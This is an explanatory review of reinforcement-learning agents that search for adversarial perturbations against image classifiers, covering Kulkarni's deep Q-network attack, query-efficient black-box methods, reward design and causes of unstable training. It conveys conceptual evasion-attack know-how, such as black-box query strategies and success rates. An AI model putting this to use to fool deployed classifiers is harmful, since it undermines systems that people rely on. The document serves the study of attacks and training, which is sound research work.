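# Reinforcement learning agents that search for adversarial perturbations: unstable training, per-class policies and greedy action selection

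## Adversarial perturbations and reinforcement learning

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained classifier give a wrong answer. The best-known examples involve photographs. Faint noise added to a picture of a cat can make a classifier output "dog", even though a person still sees a cat. Researchers usually compute this noise by optimising it for one picture at a time. A smaller body of work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical score (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. An attack agent repeatedly sends altered images to the classifier and learns which alterations tend to fool it. Its training is often unstable, partly because of how classifiers respond to small changes and partly because of how reinforcement learning estimates value.

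The weakness is older than modern image recognition. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early instances to 1988 and cites 2004 work on spam filters as a later case. In 2013, according to NIST, two groups independently discovered an effective general method for producing adversarial inputs against neural networks. NIST classifies attacks that use such inputs as "evasion attacks", in which the attacker alters only the inputs to a trained model and does not interfere with its training.

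### Classifiers, perturbations and size limits

Write an image as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). A classifier $f$ turns $x$ into $K$ scores, $f_1(x)$ to $f_K(x)$, one per class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Let $y$ be the source class, the class to which the unchanged image belongs, and suppose that the classifier gets it right to begin with. A perturbation $\delta$ is another list of $d$ numbers, which the attacker adds to $x$. The sum is an adversarial example, in the definition that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use, if

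$$\arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

In words: the classifier's answer changes, the perturbation stays within a size limit $\varepsilon$, and the result is still a valid image.

The double bars denote a norm, which reduces a list of numbers to a single size. This literature mostly uses two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one number in the list. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

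L-infinity and L2 limits can allow different perturbations of the same image. For example, an image of three grey pixels has values $(0.20, 0.50, 0.90)$. The perturbation $(0.03, -0.03, 0.01)$ has an L-infinity norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of $\sqrt{0.0009+0.0009+0.0001}\approx 0.044$. A second perturbation, $(0.04, 0, 0)$, changes only one pixel, and both its norms are 0.04. An L-infinity limit of 0.03 therefore allows only the first perturbation, while an L2 limit of 0.04 allows only the second.

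The choice of norm therefore affects which perturbations work best. Under an L-infinity limit, changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change, and Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that successful perturbations usually move every pixel value up or down by the full $\varepsilon$. Under an L2 limit, all the changes count toward a single total, and successful perturbations tend to be concentrated in a few places.

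The choice also makes published success rates hard to compare. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so $d = 3072$. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) allows an L-infinity change of 8/255 on these images, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$. *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses an L2 limit of 0.3 on the same photographs. A 60% success rate under that limit may well be harder to achieve than 100% under the L-infinity limit of 8/255.

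An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong class $t$, the target class, chosen by the attacker. Targeted attacks are harder because every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but the reverse is not true. With ten classes there are ninety possible pairs of source and target class, and a perturbation that works for one pair may not work for another.

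Attackers also need a way to tell whether they are getting warmer. Andriushchenko and colleagues use the margin

$$L = f_y(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq y} f_k(x+\delta),$$

the score of the source class minus the best score among the others. Suppose that the scores for cat, dog and ship start at 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The margin is 0.50. If a perturbation moves them to 0.41, 0.45 and 0.14, the margin is −0.04, and a negative margin means that the untargeted attack has succeeded. A perturbation that only gets the margin down to 0.30 has failed, but the attacker knows that it pushed in the right direction.

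### Access to gradients, and the cost of doing without

How an attacker lowers the margin depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training. The attacker can therefore use gradients to calculate how the margin would respond to a slight increase in each of the image's 3072 numbers, and then change all of them at once, each in the direction that lowers the margin.

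A black-box attacker has no such knowledge and can only make queries, each consisting of one input to the classifier and the output it returns. (NIST also recognises grey-box attacks, where the attacker knows, say, the architecture but not the parameters.) Some classifiers return the scores of all classes, which allows "score-based" attacks. Others return only the winning class, so a "decision-based" attack has to work without seeing how far that class's score is ahead of the others. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they use the same interface as ordinary users.

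A black-box attacker would need about 3072 queries to reconstruct the gradient for a single CIFAR-10 image by slightly changing each number in turn, and would have to repeat this for every step of the attack. Krone and colleagues add that a commercial service typically charges for each query. Black-box researchers therefore report the number of queries alongside the success rate, which is the share of inputs for which the attack works.

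Good black-box searches need far fewer queries. Square Attack, for example, recolours a randomly placed square within the size limit, queries the classifier, and keeps the change only if the margin fell (an acceptance rule). It repeats this until the classifier errs, then starts from scratch on the next image. An agent that has learned from earlier images which changes the classifier is sensitive to might make better proposals from its first query.

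Domico and colleagues call the first approach "stateless" and built their agent to exploit the second. Over the course of training, its average number of queries per successful attack fell by up to 16.9%. This gain is modest, and training itself uses additional queries, so the agent has to attack many images before it saves queries overall. It also has a strong competitor in Square Attack. In tests by Krone and colleagues, Square Attack fooled a standard CIFAR-10 classifier on all 9,498 images the classifier had got right, with a median of 67 queries.

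Using reinforcement learning does not guarantee that an agent retains anything from earlier images. Krone and colleagues distinguish agents that are trained in a separate phase before attacking new images from agents that start untrained on each image and stop as soon as they find a perturbation. Only the first kind can carry experience from one image to another.

The attack agents discussed here are reinforcement learning agents that attack a classifier, which takes no actions. Most people who see "adversarial attacks" and "reinforcement learning" in one title will instead think of attacks *on* reinforcement learning agents. The victim there might be a program that plays a video game from the screen image, and the attacker alters the image so that the program plays badly. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) work on that problem in *SEBA*, with Atari games and simulated robots as test cases.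 Their attacker also contains a learned value estimate, so the two literatures share vocabulary.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts in a loop with its environment, which is everything outside the agent's control. At time step $t$ the agent receives a state $S_t$, the information it uses to choose an action $A_t$. The environment then returns a reward $R_{t+1}$, which is a single number, and a new state $S_{t+1}$. The loop repeats until the task ends, and one run from a starting state to the end is called an episode.

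A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training changes this rule. The probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ is $\pi(a\mid s)$.

The agent receives a reward for the action it took but isn't told which action would have been best, so it can only find out how good an action is by trying it. This is the main difference from ordinary classifier training, where every example is labeled with the correct answer.

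What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^2 R_{t+3}+\dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot in a corridor receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the exit and nothing before that. If the exit is three steps away and $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it is 0.25, and at $\gamma = 0$ it is 0, because only the immediate reward counts. For a one-step agent, whose episodes end after a single action, only the immediate reward counts whatever the discount factor, since there are no later rewards to discount.

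### The Q-learning update

The Q-value of an action in a state is the return that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy would have nothing left to learn: in each state it would take the action with the highest one. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values from experience. After each step the agent revises one estimate:

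$$Q(S_t,A_t)\leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t)+\alpha\Big[R_{t+1}+\gamma\max_{a}Q(S_{t+1},a)-Q(S_t,A_t)\Big].$$

$Q(S_t,A_t)$ is the current estimate for the action that the agent took, and the arrow means "replace by". $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that followed. The term $\max_a Q(S_{t+1},a)$ is the highest current estimate among the actions available in the next state, and $\gamma$ discounts it because it lies one step ahead. The reward and the discounted maximum add up to the training target, the value that the estimate should move towards, which is unrelated to the target class of an attack. The whole bracket is the error, and the learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error that the agent corrects in one update.

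Suppose the current estimate is 0.50, the reward is 0.20, the best next estimate is 0.60, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The training target is then $0.20 + 0.9\times 0.60 = 0.74$, the error is 0.24, and the new estimate is $0.50 + 0.1\times 0.24 = 0.524$.

The agent observed only 0.20 of that 0.74. The other 0.54 comes from its own table of estimates. Training an estimate on a target that includes other estimates is called bootstrapping, and it lets the agent learn at every step without waiting for the episode to finish. Nothing follows the last step, so the next value there is zero by definition and the training target is the reward alone.

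The action with the highest current Q-value is the greedy action. An agent that always took it would never find out whether its low estimates for the other actions were mistaken. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration: with a small probability, epsilon, the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the greedy one. With ten actions and an epsilon of 0.1 it takes the greedy action 91% of the time, because one random pick in ten happens to land on it. (By an unlucky convention this epsilon shares its letter with the size limit of a perturbation.)

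### Networks, stored steps and actors

So far the estimates could sit in a table with one entry for each state and action. For images that is hopeless: 3072 numbers with 256 possible levels each make $256^{3072}$ different states. A neural network takes the place of the table. It receives the state and outputs Q-values, and training adjusts its weights $w$ to shrink the squared error

$$\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\bar w}(s',a')-Q_w(s,a)\Big)^2,$$

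where $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$ are the state, action, reward and next state of one recorded step. A change to a table entry affects that entry only. A change to the weights shifts the estimates for many states together, which is how the network can say anything about an image that it has never met.

The value network is usually trained with a replay buffer and a target network. The replay buffer stores past steps, and the training procedure draws random batches from it, so each batch mixes steps from many episodes and each step can be used many times. The target network, $\bar w$ in the formula, is a second copy of the value network that supplies the "best next estimate". It deliberately lags behind the main network. The program either copies $w$ into $\bar w$ at long intervals or moves $\bar w$ a tiny fraction of the way towards $w$ after each update, so the training targets stay nearly constant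 while the main network learns.

Finding the maximum over actions is easy when there are ten of them, but when an action consists of thousands of continuous values, such as an amount of change for each pixel, it is impossible to list every option and pick the best. Actor-critic methods instead learn both an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy and produces an action directly. The critic estimates value, and training shifts the actor towards actions that have a high estimated value or that turned out better than the critic's estimate.

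An on-policy method learns only from steps that its current policy produced. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, is on-policy. It differs from Q-learning only in using the Q-value of the action that the agent actually takes next in place of the maximum. In the example above, suppose that the next action was an exploratory one with an estimate of 0.10. Sarsa's training target is then $0.20 + 0.9\times 0.10 = 0.29$, and the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.479, whereas Q-learning raised it to 0.524 from the same step. Sarsa estimates how well the agent does with its exploration included, while Q-learning estimates the value of acting greedily from the next step on, regardless of what the agent actually did.

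That makes Q-learning an off-policy method, one that can learn from stored steps even if an older and quite different policy produced them. Actor-critic methods can be on-policy or off-policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Domico and colleagues use, is on-policy. It collects a batch of steps, uses it for a limited number of updates and then discards it. Soft actor-critic, which Krone and colleagues start from, is off-policy and keeps a replay buffer. Each step of an attack agent requires at least one query, so a method that discards its steps has to make new queries, while a method with a buffer can keep training on the results of earlier ones.

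## How the search for a perturbation becomes a reinforcement learning problem

A classifier turns an image into a list of scores, and its answer doesn't depend on earlier queries. It has no states, rewards or episodes, so a researcher training an attack agent has to decide what the agent observes, what it can change, what earns it a reward, and when an episode ends. *Deep Q learning for fooling neural networks* (Kulkarni, 2018) makes these four decisions very simply. Its agent uses Q-learning with a neural network, usually called a deep Q-network (DQN). The agent observes the classifier's scores for all classes but not its gradients, and its attacks are untargeted.

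### What the agent sees and what it can change

The state at each step consists of the image as altered so far and the class probabilities that the classifier returned for it. The agent can use the probabilities to judge how close the image is to a change of label. The classifier is a fixed function, so the pixels determine the probabilities, but an agent that saw only pixels would have to learn to imitate the classifier before it could make this judgment. Including the probabilities requires no extra queries, because the agent has to query the classifier anyway.

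The class probabilities in the state also identify the source class, which is the class the classifier gave the unchanged image. This class has the highest probability until the episode ends, because the episode ends as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. However, the state does not include the original image, so the agent cannot tell whether a bright patch in one corner was in the photograph or whether it added the patch earlier in the episode.

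Krone and colleagues train a new agent for every image and end each episode after one step. Because the state never varies, they remove it from both the actor and the critic.

Each action in Kulkarni's design adds a fixed amount, $\lambda$, to the values of one block of 2 by 2 pixels. MNIST's grey images of handwritten digits are 28 by 28 pixels, so there are 14 × 14 = 196 possible actions, one per block. The 32 by 32 photographs in CIFAR-10 give 256. The researcher sets $\lambda$ before training, and the agent cannot vary it, darken a block, or undo a change that turned out to be useless.

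This coarseness lets the agent find the greedy action by comparing a few hundred Q-values, so it doesn't need a separate actor.

With so few actions, an attacker could also choose the first step without learning, by using 196 queries to test every block on a digit. But there are 19,110 pairs of blocks and over 1.2 million sets of three. A learned policy is useful if it can find good combinations without trying most of them.

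This design limits the perturbation through $\lambda$ and the episode length, which is at most fifteen steps, rather than through an explicit size limit $\varepsilon$. Fifteen different blocks cover 60 pixels, or 7.7% of an MNIST image and 5.9% of a CIFAR-10 image. Kulkarni describes the agent as modifying different blocks, but the formula for an action doesn't rule out choosing the same block twice, in which case the changes add up.

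### What the reward favours

The agent receives 10 when the classifier's answer changes, −1 if the answer is still the same after the fifteenth change, and −0.1 for every other step. The discount factor is 0.9. If the agent succeeds on its third step, its return from the start of the episode is

$$-0.1 + 0.9\times(-0.1) + 0.9^2\times 10 = 7.91.$$

For success on step $k$ the same sum comes to

$$G = 11\times 0.9^{\,k-1} - 1,$$

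which is 10 on the first step, 4.26 on the eighth and about 1.52 on the fifteenth. A failed episode has fourteen step penalties, worth −0.77 after discounting, and a final −1, worth −0.23. Together they make exactly −1.

An endless series of −0.1 rewards with a discount factor of 0.9 also adds up to −1, so the final penalty equals what the agent would have lost by continuing to fail forever. Failure therefore has a discounted return of −1 counted from any step, and this value does not depend on the number fifteen.

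Adding 1 to every return makes the agent's preferences easier to see. Failure is then worth 0, and success on step $k$ is worth $11\times 0.9^{k-1}$. An agent that received 11 for success and nothing else would rank all policies in the same order, so the two penalties have no effect on which policy is best at this discount factor. The agent favors success in fewer steps only because discounting reduces the value of success by a tenth for every extra step.

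The agent should prefer to fool the classifier with few changes, as Kulkarni wanted, and should accept quite a lot of risk to do so. Certain success on the fifteenth step is worth 1.52. A 29% chance of success on the third step, with failure otherwise, is worth $0.29\times 7.91 - 0.71 \approx 1.58$, so an agent that maximised its return would take the gamble. But Kulkarni measures performance by the share of images whose label changes, which counts late and early successes equally, so the policy that maximises the return may not maximise the success rate.

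The reward also doesn't reflect partial progress. Suppose a change moves the probability of "cat" from 0.70 to 0.60 and "dog" from 0.20 to 0.30. The agent receives −0.1, the same as for a change that did nothing. Krone and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the best wrong class's probability minus the logarithm of the source class's probability. In this example their reward would rise from −1.25 to −0.69, so the agent would learn from that one query that the change had helped.

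In Kulkarni's version, no reward distinguishes good blocks from bad ones until the agent finds a complete success, and bootstrapping must then propagate that reward back to the earlier steps. On MNIST with $\lambda = 0.5$, random choice succeeds on only 0.6% of images. The replay buffer holds 1,000 steps, or about 67 failed episodes, so the buffer of an agent acting purely at random would contain no successes about two thirds of the time.

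Kulkarni also tried a maximum reward of 1 instead of 10, and success rates were better with 10 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is surprising because, if the other rewards stay the same, both versions rank every policy in the same order. With a maximum reward of 1, success on step $k$ is worth $2\times 0.9^{k-1} - 1$. Adding 1 gives $2\times 0.9^{k-1}$, compared with $11\times 0.9^{k-1}$ for a maximum reward of 10. An agent that computed its Q-values exactly would therefore behave identically under both rewards.

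The difference must therefore come from how the network learns, or from chance. A larger reward may make good actions stand out from the errors in the network's estimates, but Kulkarni doesn't test an explanation. The comparison is an early hint that the outcome of training can depend on numerical settings that don't change the task.

### Training and results

Kulkarni trained the agent on 5,000 randomly chosen images from the MNIST test set and measured its success on the other 5,000. During training, Kulkarni also checked the agent on 300 images that it did not train on. Epsilon, the probability of a random action, started at 0.9 and fell by 0.1 after every 300 images. After each image, the program stored the new steps, drew a batch of 32 from the replay buffer and updated the network. Kulkarni does not describe a target network. The procedure for CIFAR-10 was similar.

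The agent's network is much larger than the classifier it attacks. For MNIST, the agent has about 6 million parameters and the classifier about 184,000. For CIFAR-10, the agent has about 8 million and the classifier about 776,000.

Training on 5,000 images takes up to 75,000 queries, one for each change. Square Attack needed an average of 147 queries per image in Krone and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, so it could attack about 500 images with 75,000 queries. Kulkarni also ran a check on 300 images after every update, which takes up to 4,500 queries each time. A real attacker could run this check far less often.

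The trained agent did much better than an agent that chose blocks at random:

| Data and size of change | Success rate, Kulkarni's trained agent | Success rate, random choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST, λ = 0.5 | 52.9% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, λ = 0.7 | 72.6% | 2.1% |
| MNIST, λ = 0.8 | 91.3% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 0.05 | 21.0% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 0.1 | 43.9% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10, λ = 0.15 | 53.2% | 16.6% |

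The agent learned something about where to perturb an image. At the largest change, it succeeded about 21 times as often as random choice on MNIST and about three times as often on CIFAR-10. For most MNIST images, it needed to perturb only a couple of blocks.

But the MNIST changes don't seem small. On a scale from black (0) to white (1), $\lambda = 0.8$ turns a black square light grey. Kulkarni observes that the agent learned to make the classifier output 7 for a 1 by changing blocks to the left of the digit. A person would turn a 1 into a 7 in roughly the same way, so some of these attacks may succeed as much because the agent redrew the digit as because the classifier has a weakness.

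On CIFAR-10, how large the perturbations look depends on the norm. The three values of $\lambda$ are between 1.6 and 4.8 times the L-infinity limit of 8/255 that Krone and colleagues call typical. The perturbations look less extreme by L2 length because the agent changes so few pixels. If an action changes all three colour channels, three blocks at $\lambda = 0.05$ have a length of 0.30, the limit that Domico and colleagues mostly use. At $\lambda = 0.15$, a single block already has a length of 0.52.

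Random choice is also a weak baseline because it keeps every change, whether or not it helps. Even a simple random search with an acceptance rule discards useless changes, but Kulkarni doesn't compare the agent with one. Current untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 do much better. Krone and colleagues' agent fooled its classifier on every test image, with a median of 50 queries. Their attack can alter every pixel and use up to 10,000 queries, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but Kulkarni's 53.2%, at a larger change per pixel, is not a strong result today.

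The success rate itself has a smaller problem. Kulkarni defines it as the percentage of image labels changed and doesn't mention excluding images that the classifier had already misclassified. The CIFAR-10 classifier was right on only 82.16% of test images. For the rest, an attack might change the label to the correct one and still count as successful.

Kulkarni also trained an agent against a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Training used 70,000 images and blocks of 14 by 14 pixels, which again gives 256 actions. Kulkarni plots success over training and shows a few examples. In one, the classifier changed its answer from "hook" to "worm" after the agent slightly altered a part of the picture that contained a worm-like pattern. Kulkarni suggests that, where possible, the agent pushes the classifier towards something already in the image.

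In each of these experiments, one network attacks images of every class, and any misclassification counts as a success. The agent can therefore learn that a 1 turns easily into a 7 without learning how to turn a 1 into a 4.

### The missing step count

Q-learning assumes that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. This is the Markov property, and a task that has it is a Markov decision process. If the property holds, one value per state and action is enough, however the agent reached that state. Kulkarni's state doesn't have the property, because it leaves out how many of the fifteen steps the agent has used. That number determines whether the next unsuccessful change brings a penalty of 0.1 and the episode continues, or a penalty of 1 and the episode ends.

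Suppose an image needs two more well-chosen changes before the classifier gives a wrong answer. The best return is $-0.1 + 0.9\times 10 = 8.9$ if at least two steps remain, but −1 if only the fifteenth step remains. The network receives the same input in both cases, so it can output only one estimate, and training on the squared error pulls that estimate towards the average return. If the agent meets such an image equally often at each of the fifteen steps, the average is $(14\times 8.9 - 1)/15 = 8.24$, which is slightly too low for the first fourteen steps and far too high for the last.

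Bootstrapping then spreads the error to other states. Suppose an image needs three more changes but only two steps remain. Success is impossible, so the true value is −1. After one good change, the image needs two more, and the network estimates the value of such an image at 8.24. The training target for the earlier step is therefore $-0.1 + 0.9\times 8.24 \approx 7.32$, as if the agent still had time to succeed.

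Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) analysed this problem for reinforcement learning in general in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe it as state aliasing, in which different situations look identical to the agent. One of their examples is a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of −1, standing still gives 0, and an episode lasts at most three steps. An agent that knows the remaining time goes to the nearest reward if it can get there in time and otherwise stays put. Without that information, the agent always heads for the nearest reward, even when it cannot reach it before the episode ends.

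Their formula for the values that the second agent learns shows why. It gives about 31.3 for a cell two moves away from the 50, but the correct value is 47.5 with two steps left and 0 with one step left.

An attack agent in Kulkarni's design cannot stand still, so it cannot waste moves in this way, but the missing step count can still make it choose the wrong block. Suppose that, among images that look alike to the network, changing block A fools the classifier immediately in 30% of cases and otherwise never leads to success. Changing block B never works immediately but guarantees success on the next step. Block A is worth $0.3\times 10 + 0.7\times(-1) = 2.3$ at any time, while block B is worth 8.9 if another step remains and −1 if none does.

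The right policy is to choose B until the last step, then A. Without a step count, the agent's estimate for B is again about 8.24, so it chooses B on the last step too and loses a 30% chance.

Pardo and colleagues propose two remedies, depending on the purpose of the time limit. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time in its input. If the researcher cuts episodes short only to give the agent more varied experience, the program should still bootstrap at the cut, as though the episode continued.

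Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between "termination" and "truncation" in *Gymnasium*, a widely used software library for reinforcement learning. No more rewards can follow termination, so the next value is zero, but after truncation the agent could have collected more, so the training target includes an estimate of the last state's value. Their example is a racing car that is about to crash just beyond the finishing line. The crash doesn't matter if the race ends at the line, but the driver should slow down if only the recording stops there. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using such an estimate at time limits, known as bootstrapping, as standard practice for off-policy methods.

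Applying the second remedy to Kulkarni's agent would remove the final −1. For an image that needs two more changes, the target on the fifteenth step would then be 8.9, the same as on every earlier step, so the targets would no longer conflict. For an image that the agent cannot attack successfully, the target would stay at −1, because an endless series of step penalties is also worth −1. But the agent would learn to attack as if it had unlimited time, and it would still choose block B on the last step.

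The first remedy fits this task better because the fifteen-step deadline is part of the attack, since it is the only limit on both the number of queries and the number of altered pixels. This remedy would require one extra input number.

Some newer attack agents have such an input. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, start from an image that already fools the classifier and restore as many pixels as possible to their original values. Their agent is also a deep Q-network, and one of the 56 entries in its state is the share of the query budget that remains. They avoid calling this an exact Markov state, because it summarises the progress of the search and leaves out the image. When they hid the state from the agent or shuffled it, performance dropped significantly. Those tests affect all 56 entries together, so they don't isolate how much the budget entry contributes.

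The best direct evidence comes from simulated robots. Pardo and colleagues trained PPO agents with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 control tasks, and knowing the time improved both performance and stability on several of them. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agents that didn't know the time often performed as well at first but then stopped improving. As they got better at staying upright, more of their episodes reached the time limit, and the conflicting returns became more frequent. Without discounting, their training often diverged drastically.

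The pattern is reversed for an attack agent because success ends the episode early. On MNIST at $\lambda = 0.8$, random choice runs out of steps on 95.6% of images, while Kulkarni's trained agent does so on only 8.7%. The conflict should therefore fade as the agent improves. It persists on CIFAR-10 at $\lambda = 0.05$, where the trained agent still runs out of steps on 79% of images.

This shift also matters for the replay buffer. Pardo and colleagues point out that how often episodes reach the time limit depends on the agent's current behaviour, so old steps become misleading as that behaviour changes. In a grid task where larger buffers had badly hurt learning, handling the time limit correctly made buffer size almost irrelevant. Kulkarni's buffer of 1,000 steps is small enough to limit this damage, since failed episodes replace all its contents after about 67 images.

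Kulkarni's agent was not compared with a version that was given the step count, so the effect of leaving it out is unknown. Pardo and colleagues note that agents without this information often manage reasonably well, for instance when the observations contain clues about the time or when the discount factor is low enough. A discount factor of 0.9 weakens the influence of a distant deadline, but not of one that is a step away. On MNIST, each change at $\lambda = 0.8$ leaves a light grey square on a mostly black background, and a network could learn to count these squares. At $\lambda = 0.05$ on a colour photograph, the marks are faint and the agent has no original to compare with. If the missing count hurt performance, it probably did so on CIFAR-10 at the smallest change, where the clues are weakest and most episodes reach the deadline.

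## What unstable training means for an attack agent

Researchers use "unstable training" for at least four problems: value estimates that grow far beyond any possible return, a policy that keeps switching between actions, a policy that settles too early on nearly identical actions, and large differences between runs that differ only in their random seed. An agent can have one without the others, so each needs its own plot.

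The training loss, which most training programs display by default, can't replace these plots. A value network's loss is the average squared error between its estimates and their training targets. Those targets contain the network's own estimates, so a low loss may only mean that the estimates are consistent with each other. In ordinary classifier training, the targets are fixed labels, so a falling loss means that the predictions are getting closer to the labels, at least on the training images.

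Kulkarni's reward is an extreme example. An agent that never fools the classifier has a return of −1 from every step. Suppose its network outputs −1 for every image and every block. The training target is then $-0.1 + 0.9\times(-1) = -1$ before the last step and −1 on the last step, so the loss on a buffer full of failures is zero. But all the Q-values are equal, so the agent can't use them to choose between blocks.

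### Value estimates that grow beyond any possible return

A researcher can detect growing estimates by plotting the largest absolute Q-value during training, with a line marking the largest return that the rewards allow. In Kulkarni's design, no return can exceed 10, so an estimate of 50 must be wrong.

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, tracked this quantity for deep Q-networks on 57 Atari video games. Their rewards lay between −1 and 1 and their discount factor was 0.99, so no return could exceed $1/(1-0.99)=100$. They call estimates beyond that limit "soft divergence". It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which has no target network. Estimates frequently passed a million, but they never became infinite and typically fell back below 100. Truly unbounded growth is therefore a theoretical danger more than a common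 outcome, at least in these games.

Runs with impossible Q-value estimates tended to score worse. However, adding 900 to every Q-value doesn't change which one is highest, and a few runs with values around 1,000 still did reasonably well, probably because the order of the actions was roughly right.

The loss can be small even when values are inflated, because errors in the estimate and its target partly cancel, as Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* If every estimate is 10 too high and the discount factor is 0.9, the training target is 9 too high, and the measured error is only 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the measured error is also 1 when every estimate is 100 too high. The full error would appear only at the last step of each episode, where the target is the reward alone.

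Gaps in the replay buffer can hide the error. Suppose two successive states both have a true value of 0, but the network outputs 9 for the first and 10 for the second. With a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, the training target for the first is $0.9\times 10 = 9$, which the network already outputs. Unless the buffer also contains a step taken from the second state, nothing in the data shows that either number is wrong.

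### A policy that keeps switching between actions

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured switching directly by comparing the greedy action in a sample of states before and after an update. On Atari games, a single update changed the greedy action in roughly 10% of states. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median guess was 1,000.

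Switching is not always a failure. In Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with every update after the agent's performance had levelled off. Switching can even help, because it makes the agent try different actions. In many games, agents that took no random actions after the first 2% of training still learned well, but performance often collapsed when Schaul and colleagues also removed most of the switching.

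Plotting an attack agent's switching rate and success rate on the same fixed set of images helps show whether the switching is harmful. Switching between two blocks that both fool the classifier is harmless, but if the success rate jumps up and down as the actions switch, the agent is losing attacks it had already learned. For an agent with continuous actions, the equivalent measure is how much its perturbation for each image changes after an update.

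A switch between two close Q-values barely changes the loss. If two blocks have estimates of 4.26 and 4.25, raising the second by 0.02 reverses their order, but an error of that size adds only 0.0004 to the squared error. The loss also covers only the states in the current batch, but an update can change the network's outputs for other states, as *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes. Schaul and colleagues found similar rates of switching when they trained on observed returns without bootstrapping, so a policy can switch rapidly even when nothing is inflating its values.

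### Early collapse onto nearly identical actions

An agent has collapsed if it proposes almost the same perturbation for every image before it has learned to attack them. To detect this, one can plot the average distance between its perturbations for randomly chosen pairs of images, with any exploration noise turned off. For an agent with a fixed list of actions, one can instead plot the share of images that receive the most common action. Either curve has to be read alongside the success rate, because one perturbation may work on many images.

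Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, found that DDPG training can collapse while the loss falls to zero. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is an off-policy actor-critic method that moves the actor's action in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. In their test, an agent on a line needed only a tiny step left to earn the reward. DDPG still failed in about 1% of 10,000 runs, even though the agent took a random action 10% of the time and so kept finding the reward.

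In the failed runs, the actor had drifted to taking the largest possible step to the right in every state. A slightly smaller step to the right also earned no reward, so the critic's estimates were flat around the actor's choice and gave it no direction for improvement. The critic stopped changing too, because its estimates matched their training targets. Matheron and colleagues also tried switching to a perfect policy for collecting experience after 20,000 steps, but the stuck agents did not recover.

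### Runs that differ only in their random seed

A random seed is a number that fixes all the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the exploratory actions. To see its effect, a researcher has to repeat the training with several seeds and plot each run as a separate curve.

*Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (North, Kaluskar and colleagues, 2026) reports per-seed results for deep Q-networks that attack intrusion detectors, which classify network traffic instead of images. In one setting, the success rates for three seeds were 37.8%, 63.7% and 84.2%. The mean of 61.9% alone would not show that one agent usually failed while the other two usually succeeded.

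The seed can even affect an agent's actions more than the detector does. When the agents could observe nothing about the traffic, two of the three seeds led to exactly the same sequence of actions against three different detectors, even though the detectors' outputs differed. A researcher who reused seeds without noticing this could mistake one strategy for three independent discoveries.

Three runs are also too few to find rare failures. A failure that affects 1% of seeds, as in Matheron and colleagues' test, would be missing from three runs 97% of the time and from ten runs 90% of the time. Domico and colleagues ran ten trials of each attack and plotted the average return, success rate, queries and perturbation size with 95% confidence intervals. These intervals show how uncertain the average is, but not whether one run failed completely.

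Comparing losses between runs doesn't help, because each run has its own buffer and training targets. A run that has only failed has very predictable rewards, so its loss may well be lower than a successful run's.

### Steady convergence to a poor policy

An agent can avoid all four problems and still attack badly. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) examines a case where the Q-values neither diverged nor reached their optimal values. An attack agent that doesn't know how many steps remain could likewise learn to choose the wrong block at the last step in every run. More stable training would only make it reach that policy more reliably, so the researcher has to change the task, for example by adding the step count to the state.

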